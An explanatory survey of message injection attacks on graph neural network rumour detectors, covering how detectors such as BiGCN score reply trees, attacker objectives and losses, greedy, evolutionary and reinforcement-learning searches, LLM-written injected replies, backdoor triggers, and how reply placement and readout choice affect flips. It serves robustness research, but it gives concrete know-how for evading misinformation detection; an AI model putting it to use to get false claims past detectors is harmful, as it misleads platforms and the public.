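# Message injection attacks on graph-based rumour detectors

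## What does a graph-based rumour detector read, and what can an attacker add?

A message injection attack tries to fool an automated rumour detector by adding replies or reshares to the discussion around a social media post. Graph-based detectors judge a post partly by how people respond to it. They treat the post and everything below it as a graph and classify that graph with a neural network. Anyone with an account can respond, so an attacker can leave the false claim as it is and add a few messages underneath to try to change the verdict from "rumour" to "non-rumour". Researchers run these attacks on stored datasets to learn how far to trust the detectors.

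In a small invented thread, somebody posts that a city's tap water is unsafe. One person asks for a source, and another replies to them with a denial from the water company. A third, who lives in the city, disagrees with the claim. Three more accounts repost the claim without comment, one of them from another's repost.

```
1  source post: "The tap water here is unsafe to drink"
├── 2  reply: "Who says so?"
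│   └── 3  reply: "The water company denies it"
├── 4  reply: "I live here, the water is safe to drink"
├── 5  reshare
└── 6  reshare
    └── 7  reshare
```

The figure shows a message propagation tree. Its root is the source post, the post whose truth is in question, and every other message links to the one message it answers or reshares. In *SINCon*, a paper on defending such detectors, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the tree as a pair $G = (\mathcal{X}, \mathbf{A})$, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the list of messages and $\mathbf{A}$ is a table of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever one message responds to another. Our seven messages give a 7 × 7 table with six 1s, because every message except the root has exactly one parent.

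The responses to a post can help distinguish a rumour from other posts. *Semantic Evolvement Enhanced Graph Autoencoder for Rumor Detection* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two typical patterns. In one, most early comments agree with a false post and many later ones debunk it. In the other, people keep questioning the post and bringing evidence against it, whereas comments under a true post tend to discuss the matter in more depth without trying to refute it. The shape of the tree may also help. *Towards Propagation Uncertainty* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Soroush Vosoughi which found that rumours spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than the truth.

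These are tendencies, and they take time to show. Tao and colleagues point out that young threads have similar structures because few people have responded yet. Even so, the detector in *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks* (Bian, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) reached fairly high accuracy very soon after the source post appeared. Much of the verdict therefore probably comes from the source post's own words, which an outside attacker can't change.

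### From messages to a verdict

The detector first turns each message into a list of numbers, its feature vector. Bian and colleagues give each of 5,000 words a TF-IDF weight. This weight rises with the word's frequency in the message and falls with the number of messages that contain it. Tao and colleagues use BERT, a pretrained language model whose vectors reflect context as well as vocabulary.

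Next comes the graph neural network (GNN), which updates each message's vector by combining it with the vectors of its neighbours in the tree. The version that Bian and colleagues build on, the graph convolutional network (GCN), computes one layer as

$$\mathbf{H}^{(k)} = \sigma\left(\hat{\mathbf{A}}\,\mathbf{H}^{(k-1)}\,\mathbf{W}^{(k-1)}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{A}} = \tilde{\mathbf{D}}^{-1/2}(\mathbf{A}+\mathbf{I})\,\tilde{\mathbf{D}}^{-1/2}.$$

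The matrix $\mathbf{H}^{(k-1)}$ has one row per message, which holds that message's vector from the previous layer. Adding the identity matrix $\mathbf{I}$ links every message to itself, so it keeps some of its own content. $\tilde{\mathbf{D}}$ holds the number of links each message has, and dividing by the square roots of those counts keeps messages with many links from dominating the others. $\mathbf{W}$ is a matrix of weights learned in training. The function $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

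For example, if we ignore the direction of the links, message 2 in our thread has three links (to the source post, to message 3 and to itself), the source post has five and message 3 has two. The layer therefore mixes $1/\sqrt{15} \approx 0.26$ of the source post's vector, $1/3 \approx 0.33$ of message 2's own and $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$ of message 3's, before it applies $\mathbf{W}$ and $\sigma$. A second layer repeats the step on the mixed vectors, so content travels two links. The source post's vector then includes content from the water company's denial, which is two steps below it.

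Other GNNs change the mixing rule. A graph attention network (GAT), for example, learns how much weight each neighbour should get.

After the last layer $L$ there is still one vector per message, while the detector owes a single verdict for the thread. The step that gets from many vectors to one is the readout, and the commonest choice is a plain average:

$$\mathbf{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}_u^{(L)}.$$

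Some detectors take the maximum of each feature instead. A final layer turns $\mathbf{s}$ into one score $z_c$ per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$\hat{y}_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With a score of 2 for "rumour" and 0 for "non-rumour", the detector gives "rumour" a probability of about 0.88.

Training fits the weights to threads with known labels by making the cross-entropy loss small. In the form that Tao and colleagues give, for $N$ threads and $C$ classes, it is

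$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{C} y_{k,j}\,\log \hat{y}_{k,j},$$

where $y_{k,j}$ is 1 for the true class of thread $k$ and 0 for the others. All but one term per thread drops out, so the loss is just the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the right answer. If our thread is a rumour, a probability of 0.88 costs about 0.13, and a probability of 0.12 costs about 2.1. Once training ends the weights stay fixed, and an attacker who comes along later faces a fixed function from threads to probabilities.

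### BiGCN and the models after it

Much of the attack literature targets BiGCN, a detector by Bian and colleagues. They argued that a GCN without directions loses track of who responded to whom, so BiGCN runs two directed GCNs side by side. In the top-down network, each message takes in the vector of its parent, and in the bottom-up network, it takes in the vectors of its responses. Message 2 therefore takes in the vector of the source post in the first network and that of message 3 in the second. Each network has two layers and averages its own message vectors, and the classifier uses the two averages joined end to end.

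After each layer, BiGCN also appends to every message's vector a copy of the source post's vector from the previous layer. The first copy is the source post's original text vector, which no reply can alter. In the bottom-up network, the second copy also includes information from direct replies to the source post. Bian and colleagues tested four versions of their model with and without this feature, and each did worse without it. The full model's accuracy was 0.961 on threads from the Chinese platform Weibo, and 0.886 and 0.880 on two Twitter datasets.

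Three later detectors recur as targets:

- GACL, which Sun, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Graph Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, designed with added or deleted comments in mind, learns from comparisons between threads of the same and of different classes, and from deliberately conflicting samples.
- EBGCN, the model of Wei and colleagues, treats the links themselves as uncertain and recomputes their weights from the difference between the two messages' vectors.
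- GARD, the model of Tao and colleagues, gets an extra training task: it has to reconstruct the features of a message from those of its parent and the other way round, and so picks up how the meaning of a discussion shifts.

### What an outsider can change

Suppose that an attacker wants to rescue the tap water claim. They can write new messages, and they can choose which message each one answers. They cannot edit message 3 or make message 4 disappear. In terms of the table of links, with rows for the message that gets a response and columns for the message that gives it, the thread after the attack looks like this:

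$$\mathbf{A}' = \begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{A} & \mathbf{B}\\ \mathbf{0} & \mathbf{C}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new table keeps the old one, $\mathbf{A}$, unchanged in one corner. $\mathbf{B}$ records which injected messages reply to old ones, and $\mathbf{C}$ records which reply to each other. The zeros are there because no old message replies to a new one. Zhang and colleagues add two conditions: every injected message has exactly one parent, so each new column contains a single 1, and the attacker can inject at most Δ messages, which is the injection budget. The old messages also keep their original feature vectors, so the attacker can change the verdict only through the GNN layers and the readout.

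Limiting the attacker to adding messages is meant to make the attack realistic. Jin, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Backdoor Attack on Propagation-based Rumor Detectors* that attackers on a real platform cannot tamper with other users' posts, and that the platform may keep a record even of posts that users delete themselves. This describes an outsider fairly, but it may underestimate what some rumour spreaders can do. Wei and colleagues, in the EBGCN paper, mention rumour producers who get opposing voices removed as well as creating fake support.

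Earlier attacks on GNNs gave the attacker much more freedom. RL-S2V and Nettack, two of the first, add and delete links or alter the features of existing nodes, up to a set limit. A few changed links are hard to notice in many graphs, but they are easy to spot in a tree. Adding a link from message 3 to message 5 gives message 5 two parents, which no reply or reshare can have. Deleting the link between messages 1 and 2 leaves message 2 as a reply with no parent. A platform could catch either change by checking that every message except the first has exactly one parent.

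### When the attacker strikes, and what they know

Adding messages to a thread that a trained detector is about to classify is an evasion attack, which changes only the detector's input. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first plants a pattern, called a trigger, in some of the training threads and gives those threads a chosen label. The resulting detector behaves normally on ordinary threads but returns the chosen label whenever the trigger appears. In Jin and colleagues' version, the trigger is itself a set of injected messages, so both kinds of attack end with someone adding responses to a thread.

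Jin and colleagues also have evidence that rewiring, besides being conspicuous, works poorly against these detectors. They tried five existing graph backdoors on a plain GCN, without even requiring the result to remain a tree. On Twitter16, a dataset of 818 threads, the four methods that work mainly through links forced the chosen verdict in 0.01% to 11.6% of trials. The fifth, which also sets the features of the nodes it adds, succeeded in 96.3%. One of the four reached 68.8% on another dataset, so changing links can sometimes work, but what the new nodes contain seems to matter much more than how the attacker rearranges the graph.

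Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the detector. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, a grey-box attacker knows only the type of model, such as a GAT, and a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. *Message Injection Attack on Rumor Detection under the Black-Box Evasion Setting* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies the black-box case and uses a large language model to write the replies.

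These labels describe only what the attacker knows about the model. The attacker in Jin and colleagues' paper does not know the target's architecture but can insert altered threads with false labels into its training set. An attacker who knows little about the target will often train a surrogate model, a stand-in detector, and prepare the attack against it, hoping that the attack will also work on the target. Zhang and colleagues test surrogates that are the same kind of model as the target and surrogates that are a different kind.

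One more quantity comes up again and again, because attackers use it to choose what a new message should contain. Homophily is the tendency of linked messages to have similar content, and the usual measure is the cosine similarity of their original feature vectors:

$$\mathrm{sim}(x_u, x_v) = \frac{\mathbf{h}_u^{(0)}\cdot\mathbf{h}_v^{(0)}}{\lVert\mathbf{h}_u^{(0)}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{h}_v^{(0)}\rVert}.$$

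It equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. Zhang and colleagues also define a version for the whole thread, root-centric homophily, which compares every message with the source post:

$$\mathrm{sim}_{\mathrm{root}}(G) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathrm{sim}(x_j, x_1).$$

Strictly, an average over the responses would divide by $n-1$, but the difference is small in a long thread. Jin and colleagues measured average similarity in two Twitter datasets and found it very high in most threads, which they attributed to everyone discussing the same post.

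Two messages can be similar in this sense and still disagree. Message 4 in our example contradicts the source post but shares most of its words, so their TF-IDF encodings will be close. The similarity also depends on the encoding. Two messages with no words in common have zero similarity under TF-IDF even if they mean the same thing, while a language model may encode them similarly.

### One tree per thread, or one graph for everything

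The detectors described so far treat each thread as a separate graph and classify the whole graph. A second family of detectors uses one large graph of users and news posts, where a link connects a user to a post they shared. Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023) call this a user-post sharing graph in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*. These detectors classify each news post, which is a single node in the graph. The GNN layers work much as before, except that a post's neighbours are the accounts that shared it, and their feature vectors come from what those accounts have previously posted. Training again uses cross-entropy, summed over the labelled news posts.

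A reply in a tree affects only one thread, whereas a share in the big graph links a post to an account and, through the account, to everything else it has shared. If an account with a long record of sharing real news shares a false story, the story becomes linked to that news. The attacker can also create such links indirectly, by having an account that already shared the false story share reliable ones. Wang and colleagues let their attacker add shares but never delete them, for much the same reason as in the tree: the platform may keep a record of a share that a user has withdrawn. Their attack is a grey-box evasion attack, though the attacker can see the entire graph, including features and labels.

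Wang and colleagues did not target propagation trees because, they argued, flipping a verdict there would require a great many accounts to share the post, which simple outlier measures would detect. Their objection applies to shares, but an attacker can also choose the content of a reply, and both Luo and colleagues and Jin and colleagues later attacked trees with such messages. In *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), several of whom had built EBGCN, survey the two families and the backdoors separately, under comment manipulation, structure manipulation and the poisoning of propagation data.

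### The datasets

Nearly all of this work rests on a handful of public collections.

| Dataset | Released | Contents | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 2016 | 4,664 threads, in Chinese | two classes |
| PHEME | 2016, this nine-event version 2018 | 2,402 or 6,425 Twitter threads | true, false or unverified rumour; or rumour and non-rumour |
| Twitter15 | 2017 | 1,490 threads | non-rumour; true, false or unverified rumour |
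| Twitter16 | 2017 | 818 threads | the same four |
| FakeNewsNet | 2018 | news stories and the users who shared them, in two parts, Politifact and Gossipcop | fake or real |

Labels vary between datasets and between papers. In Twitter15 and Twitter16, a rumour can be true, and "non-rumour" is a separate class. Weibo has only two classes, and Bian and colleagues call 2,351 of its threads true rumours, while Zhang and colleagues call the same threads non-rumours. The size of PHEME depends on the task. Wei and colleagues sort its 2,402 rumours into true, false and unverified, while Jin and colleagues add 4,023 non-rumours and use the detector to distinguish them from rumours. Zhang and colleagues also use a two-class set of 992 threads that they call "Twitter", which is neither Twitter15 nor Twitter16.

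The collections are now between eight and ten years old. When a researcher injects replies from a language model into one of these threads, the replies are added to messages that people wrote before ChatGPT existed.

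## What is the attacker optimising?

The attacker looks for added messages that make the trained detector's answer as wrong as possible. Zhang and colleagues state the problem over $\mathcal{G}_r$, the rumour threads in the test set:

$$\min \sum_{G\in\mathcal{G}_r} -\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}(G'),\,y_r\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\mathcal{X}_{\text{atk}}|\le\Delta, \quad d_{\text{in}}(x_u)=1 \ \text{ for all } x_u\in\mathcal{X}_{\text{atk}}.$$

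Here $f_{\theta^*}$ is the trained detector, $y_r$ is the label "rumour", and $G'$ is the thread $G$ with the injected messages $\mathcal{X}_{\text{atk}}$ added. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy minimised during training. The two conditions are the injection budget and the one-parent rule.

Because of the minus sign, minimising the objective means maximising the loss, which training minimised. For a rumour thread, $\mathcal{L} = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the detector gives to "rumour". Each term of the sum is therefore $\ln p$, which the attacker minimises by pushing $p$ towards zero.

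Since the sum covers only rumours, an attacker gains nothing by getting a true post flagged as false. Other papers define success more broadly. *CogniDir* (2025), which deals with detectors that read a news article together with its comments, counts a changed verdict in either direction as a success, but only if the original verdict was correct.

### From loss to verdict

Suppose the detector gives our tap water thread a probability $p = 0.9$ of being a rumour. The loss is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$. The attacker adds some replies and $p drops to 0.6, which raises the loss to 0.511 but does not change the verdict. With two classes, the verdict flips when $p$ falls below 0.5 and the loss exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. At $p = 0.4$, the loss is 0.916 and the detector classifies the thread as a non-rumour.

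Twitter15 and Twitter16 have four classes, so no single threshold on the true class's probability separates correct from incorrect predictions. A probability of 0.4 is still the highest if the other three classes get 0.2 each, and the detector is certain to be wrong only below 0.25. The attacker also can't tell from a high loss which wrong label the post received. A false rumour that becomes an "unverified rumour" has a high loss but still looks suspect, so the attacker would need a loss that specifically rewards "non-rumour". Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by using two classes.

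### Why the loss is an imperfect stand-in for flips

Accuracy under attack and attack success rate count only the detector's verdicts, whereas the summed loss depends only on how far its probabilities moved.

Suppose a detector already misses one rumour, at $p = 0.45$, and just catches another, at $p = 0.55$. Pushing the first down to 0.05 adds 2.20 to the loss. Pushing the second down to 0.45 adds only 0.20, but it makes the detector miss that rumour too. An attacker who could make only one of these changes, and chose the one that increased the loss more, would pick the first, even though the detector already missed that rumour.

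A little calculus shows where the bias comes from. Let $d = z_{nr} - z_r$ be the gap between the detector's scores for "non-rumour" and "rumour", so that the verdict flips when $d$ passes zero. With two classes,

$$\mathcal{L} = \ln(1+e^{d}), \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dd} = 1-p.$$

The gain from widening the gap slightly equals the probability the detector already gives to the wrong answer, so the attacker gains most where the detector is already most wrong.

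Margin losses use the gap $d$ directly. With more than two classes, $d$ is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the true class's score. The best known margin loss is the Carlini–Wagner loss, first used against image classifiers. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) compares it with cross-entropy and proposes two alternatives: masked cross-entropy, which leaves out everything the detector already gets wrong, and the tanh margin, $\tanh(d)$. The table shows how much each loss rises per unit of $d$ for a very small step on one rumour.

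| $p$ ("rumour") | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner, $\min(d, 0)$ | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Under the Carlini–Wagner loss, the attacker gains nothing more once an item flips, but progress on a rumour scored 0.90 counts as much as progress on one scored 0.55. Geisler and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, an attacker could use the whole budget on confident items and flip none. The tanh margin concentrates effort on items near the decision boundary, on both sides.

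Geisler and colleagues attacked PubMed, a graph of 19,717 nodes, by changing links, with a budget of 1% of the existing links. With cross-entropy, the attack used much of that budget on nodes the GCN had already misclassified. On large graphs, the loss often rose while accuracy stayed the same. Masked cross-entropy made a greedy attack more than 200% stronger but hardly helped one that adjusted many links gradually. Geisler and colleagues suspect that nodes stopped counting towards the loss once they were misclassified and then drifted back across the decision boundary, which is a reason to prefer the tanh margin.

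Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, found an even sharper difference between raising the loss and flipping predictions. They altered the features of 1% of the nodes in Citeseer, a citation network, and barred the attacker from the best-connected nodes. Choosing nodes by their expected effect on the loss raised the loss almost in proportion to the strength of the alteration, but accuracy soon stopped falling. At one fixed strength, with the top 10% of nodes excluded, this method lowered a GCN's accuracy from 75.1% to 69.9%, barely better than choosing nodes at random (71.3%). A corrected method skipped nodes close to those already chosen and ignored targets that the chosen nodes would probably flip anyway. It lowered accuracy to 65.1%, even though it raised the loss the least of all the methods compared.

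### A budget for each thread

In both of these experiments the attacker divides one budget among many targets in a single graph. In message injection into trees, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues give every thread its own Δ, and a reply in one thread has no effect on any other, so the sum splits into a separate problem for each thread. Within a thread, and with two classes, the loss rises as $p$ falls. If any permitted set of messages brings $p$ below 0.5, the set with the highest loss does so. An attacker who could solve every problem exactly would therefore also get the largest possible number of flips. Geisler and colleagues likewise say that plain cross-entropy is often good enough when the attacker has a single target.

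Real searches are not exact, and an attacker might keep adding replies to a thread that has already flipped. Zhang and colleagues avoid the wasted move from 0.45 to 0.05 by stopping at the first "non-rumour" verdict. Stopping this early probably makes the attack less robust, because a thread that has only just flipped is close to the decision boundary, and one more genuine denial from a reader could flip it back. A narrow flip on a surrogate model may also fail to carry over to the real target.

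### Counting flips directly

Why not put the number of flips into the objective? In their attack on the user-post sharing graph, Wang and colleagues do this:

$$\max_{U_c,\,E_a} \sum_{v\in V_T} \mathbb{1}\big(f_{\theta^*}(E',\mathbf{X})_v \neq y_v\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |U_c|\le\Delta_u, \quad |E_a|\le\Delta_e.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the detector misclassifies the target post $v$ and 0 otherwise. $V_T$ is the set of target posts, $U_c$ the accounts that the attacker controls, $E_a$ the shares they add, $E'$ the links after the attack and $\mathbf{X}$ the node features. The attacker here has a single pool of accounts and shares for all the targets, and could easily waste them by maximising summed loss.

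The drawback of counting misclassifications is that the count doesn't show partial progress. It stays the same whether the attacker lowers a post's score from 0.9 to 0.51 or raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. *Cluster Attack* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2021), which injects fake nodes to misclassify chosen nodes in a larger graph, therefore minimises a margin loss. This loss falls to zero when the label the attacker wants gets the highest score. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) describes a compromise for attacks on links, in which the attacker optimises cross-entropy or a margin loss, draws 20 candidate graphs from the result, and keeps the one with the most misclassifications.

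A platform may also rank posts by suspicion and remove only the top few. In *Interpretable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Attacking against Graph-based Rumor Detection*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2022) built their objective around such a ranking and weighted each rumour by its influence. Counting flipped classifications separately is not enough in this setting, because if the platform removes the top three posts, pushing one rumour out of the three may move another of the attacker's own rumours into its place.

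### Why nobody solves it exactly

With any of these objectives, the attacker has to choose what each message contains and where it goes. Text is discrete, and even BiGCN's 5,000-word vocabulary allows about $10^{37}$ ten-word strings, most of them nonsense. A white-box attacker can compute which direction in feature space would raise the loss fastest, but following it may require a negative weight on "water" or half an occurrence of "safe". No reply has such features, so the attacker still has to find a real message whose features come close.

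The number of possible placements also multiplies with each injected message. If three injected replies all answer existing messages in our seven-message thread, there are $7^3 = 343$ ways to place them. The average Weibo thread in Zhang and colleagues' data has 816 messages, and they allow 50 injections, which gives $816^{50}$ placements, or more than $10^{145}$, even without counting replies to other injected messages. Attacks that can rewire a whole graph have even more possibilities to search, and Geisler and colleagues note that the resulting problems are often NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently.

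A link is either present or absent, but a common method treats it as partly present so that the attacker can use gradients. The attacker gives every possible link a value between 0 and 1, follows the gradient to adjust these values, and then rounds each link to present or absent. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, which a black-box attacker does not have.

### What the attacker gets back from the detector

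How the attacker searches depends mostly on the feedback available. With a gradient, the attacker can see how a small change in any input would affect the loss. With a score, such as the probability, the attacker can see that a reply moved $p$ from 0.9 to 0.8 and is worth keeping. With only a label, the attacker can't distinguish 0.9 from 0.51. On a real platform, an outsider would probably see only a label, such as a warning under the post, and might wait some time for it.

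Greedy search adds one message at a time. The attacker tries candidates, keeps the one that raises the loss most, and repeats until the verdict flips or the budget runs out. With 20 candidate texts, our small thread has 140 combinations of text and position in the first round and 160 in the second. Nettack uses greedy search to change links and features. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) sets out Nettack's margin loss, which the attacker computes on a two-layer GCN without activation functions. An attacker can also use gradients instead of trial and error. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018), a white-box attacker makes the link changes with the largest gradients. Without gradients, an attacker using greedy search needs scores, because labels can't rank candidates that all leave the verdict unchanged.

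A greedy attacker looks only one step ahead, so it will never try a pair of replies that work together if neither does anything alone. It does well when each addition helps less than the one before. Ma and colleagues prove that the flip count behaves roughly this way for their attack if the alterations are strong and many targets share the same weak points.

An evolutionary search works on complete plans. The attacker starts with a population of random injections, scores them all, combines parts of the best ones, makes some random changes and repeats. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) evolves the links and text of injected nodes together. It scores each plan partly by its effect on the model's confidence, which it measures by querying the model. (This is a poisoning attack, which corrupts the training data, but the search would work much the same way at test time.) Evolutionary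 search needs scores but no gradients, which may not be a great handicap. *EvA* (2025) reports an evolutionary attack on links that outperformed recent gradient-based ones, possibly because gradients describe tiny changes and a link can only be added or removed whole.

Both methods start from scratch on each new target. With reinforcement learning, the attacker instead trains a policy that chooses the next addition from the current state of the graph. The policy learns from rewards, which can be based on scores or on labels alone. Wang and colleagues use labels from a surrogate, with a reward of +1 if the target post is misclassified and −1 if it isn't. When a reward arrives only after a series of additions, it is hard to tell which ones helped, so Lyu and colleagues split each final reward among the steps. Lan and Yuan (2026) argue in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning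 for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* that earlier black-box methods were weaker because they chose a new node's features separately from its links. Their policy chooses the two together.

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021) describes another search method, which uses the results of earlier queries to predict which change to try next. It attacks classifiers of whole graphs, the same kind of task as judging a thread, although the experiments changed only links. The paper names fake news detectors as a possible target of misuse. *Hard Label Black Box Node Injection Attack on Graph Neural Network* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that injects nodes into whole graphs using only the labels the classifier returns. An attacker who sees only labels could add enough replies to a thread to flip the verdict, then remove the unnecessary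 ones.

HMIA-LLM, the attack by Luo and colleagues that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, needs even less searching. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the attacker never computes the loss in the formula at the top of this section. The attacker chooses the text by its similarity to the source post and the position by how well connected the existing messages are, and uses the detector's classification only to decide when to stop.

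## How do a few added replies change the prediction?

An injected reply affects the verdict in two ways. Its own vector goes into the readout with all the others. The reply also changes the vectors of nearby messages, because each GNN layer mixes every message's vector with those of its neighbours. Suppose an attacker replies to message 4 in our tap water thread. The text of message 4 stays the same, but after the first layer its vector contains some of the attacker's content. After the second layer, the source post's vector does too.

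### Dilution in the readout

If a detector averages its message vectors and has a linear final layer, scoring the average vector gives the same number as scoring each message and averaging the scores. We can therefore treat each message as having its own score.

Suppose the verdict is "rumour" if the mean score is above zero. The $n$ genuine messages average +0.3, and each of the $k$ injected ones scores −0.9. If we ignore for now what the injected messages do to their neighbours, the mean after the attack is

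$$\frac{0.3\,n - 0.9\,k}{n+k},$$

which is negative once $k$ exceeds $n/3$. A thread of 20 messages flips at 7 additions, and a thread of 1,000 flips at 334. With 50 additions, the attacker can push the mean below zero only in threads of fewer than 150 messages.

The required number also depends on how extreme the injected messages are and how sure the detector was initially. If each injected message scored −1.8, 4 would be enough in the small thread and 167 in the large one. If the genuine messages averaged only +0.05, 56 injected messages with the original score would flip the 1,000-message thread. An attacker can therefore still flip a long thread, but has to find one that the detector was already unsure about or write much more extreme messages.

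*Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) uses a measure from robust statistics called the breakdown point, which is the smallest fraction of the data that someone must corrupt to move an estimate as far as they like. For the mean, this fraction shrinks to zero as the data grow, because a single large enough value can move the mean anywhere. In our thread of 1,000, one message with a score below −300 would be enough to change the prediction. The paper notes that attackers on real graphs can't choose values this freely, since an added neighbour has to be an actual node with its own features. A reply made of ordinary words presumably can't score −300 either, so the breakdown point describes a worst case that an attacker may never get near.

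Unlike an average readout, a maximum readout keeps only the largest value of each feature. Suppose one feature counts towards "non-rumour", and its values across the genuine messages have a maximum of 0.8 and an average of 0.4. An injected reply with a value of 2 raises the maximum to 2, whether the thread has 20 messages or 1,000. The same reply would raise the average to about 0.48 in the 20-message thread and 0.402 in the 1,000-message thread.

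However, adding messages can't lower a maximum directly. If the source post has a high value on a feature that counts towards "rumour", replies with lower values leave the maximum unchanged, so the attacker would have to change the source post's vector through the GNN layers. Long threads may also already contain a genuine message with an extreme value, which the injected message would have to exceed.

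Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling*, compare the two readouts, and a plain sum, more formally. They derive upper limits on how far a GCN's output moves, on average, when somebody changes the node features by an amount $\epsilon$. Leaving out a factor for the learned weights that all three share, the limits are

$$\text{sum: } \epsilon\sum_u \hat{w}_u, \qquad \text{average: } \frac{\epsilon}{n}\sum_u \hat{w}_u, \qquad \text{maximum: } \epsilon\sqrt{\min(n,d)}\,\max_u \hat{w}_u,$$

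where $d$ is the length of the final vectors. In a two-layer GCN, $\hat{w}_u$ is the sum of the link weights at node $u$, including its link to itself. The limit for the maximum depends on the single best connected node, which in a rumour thread will usually be the source post. Ennadir and colleagues conclude that no readout is safest in every situation. A maximum may be especially weak if the attacker reaches influential nodes, and it may hold up well if they don't.

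Their experiments are just as mixed. When a gradient-based attack changed up to 30% of the links, accuracy on a set of protein graphs fell from 73.2% to 28.2% with a maximum readout, from 70.8% to 34.2% with an average and from 74.2% to 45.8% with a sum. On a set of molecules, the maximum did slightly better than the other two. On REDDIT-B, a social network dataset and the closest of these to our subject, accuracy under attack was 69.0% with a sum, 62.0% with a maximum and 57.5% with an average. None of these attacks adds nodes, so the experiments don't measure dilution directly, but they make it hard to argue that an average readout protects a detector simply because it divides by $n$.

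### How much does position matter?

A source post with eight direct replies, all unanswered, can illustrate what happens in the GNN layers. Real threads look much like this. Cui and Jia (2025), in *Propagation Tree Is Not Deep*, measured four labelled datasets, including Weibo, Twitter15 and Twitter16, and found that 64% to 78% of replies answer the source post directly. Only 6% to 11% of those direct replies get any reply themselves. An attacker adding one message therefore mostly chooses between answering the source post and answering an unanswered reply.

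Let the detector be a two-layer GNN without activation functions or learned weights, which adds up all its node outputs at the end. If $\mathbf{P}$ is the table of link weights that each layer applies, the weight of message $v$ in the final sum is

$$w_v = \sum_u \left(\mathbf{P}^2\right)_{uv}.$$

This is the sum of column $v$ of $\mathbf{P}^2$. It counts everything the message contributes, both through its own vector and through the vectors of other messages.

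In the **plain sum** case, every link has weight 1, including each message's link to itself, and links have no direction. Then $w_v$ is the number of two-step routes from the injected message, where staying put counts as a step.

If the injected message replies to the source post, a two-step walk starting at the message can end there in two ways, by staying put twice or by going to the source post and back. It can end at the source post in two ways, because it can stay put either before or after the move. It can end at each of the other eight replies in one way, through the source post. This gives 2 + 2 + 8 = 12 possible walks.

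If it answers one of the eight replies instead, there are again two routes back to itself and two to the message it answers. The source post is the only other message within reach, and it adds one route. The total is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so attaching the same text to a reply instead of the source post cuts its weight by more than half.

**GCN normalisation.** Now use the GCN's own link weights, $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d$ counts a message's links including the one to itself. When the injected message answers the source post, it has $d = 2$ and the source post has $d = 10$. In each layer it keeps 1/2 of its own content and passes on $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.224$. After two layers,

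- the injected message holds $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + 0.224\cdot 0.224 = 0.300$ of its own content,
- the source post holds $0.224\cdot\tfrac12 + 0.224\cdot\tfrac1{10} = 0.134$,
- each of the other eight replies holds $0.224\cdot 0.224 = 0.050$, or 0.400 together.

The total is 0.834. When the injected message answers a reply, that reply has $d = 3$ and the source post has $d = 9$. The link between the injected message and the reply has weight $1/\sqrt6 \approx 0.408$, and the link between the reply and the source post has weight $1/\sqrt{27} \approx 0.192$. The injected message then holds $\tfrac14 + \tfrac16 = 0.417$, the reply holds $0.408\cdot\tfrac12 + 0.408\cdot\tfrac13 = 0.340$, and the source post holds $0.408\cdot 0.192 = 0.079$, for a total of 0.835.

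| Where the injected content ends up | Plain sum, under the source post | Plain sum, under a reply | GCN, under the source post | GCN, under a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The injected message | 2 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.417 |
| The message it answers | 2 | 2 | 0.134 | 0.340 |
| All other messages | 8 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.079 |
| Total | 12 | 5 | 0.834 | 0.835 |

(Rounding makes the last column add up to slightly more than its total.)

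The two rules use different scales, so we also compare the injected message's share of the total weight of all messages. Under the plain sum, that share is 8.8% in one position and 4.1% in the other. Under the GCN rule, it is 9.1% or 9.0%. The contrast is greater in a longer thread. With 800 direct replies instead of eight, the plain sum gives weights of 804 and 5, while the GCN rule gives 0.762 and 0.765. The benefit of a good position therefore depends on the aggregation rule, and in this example there is almost no benefit under the GCN rule.

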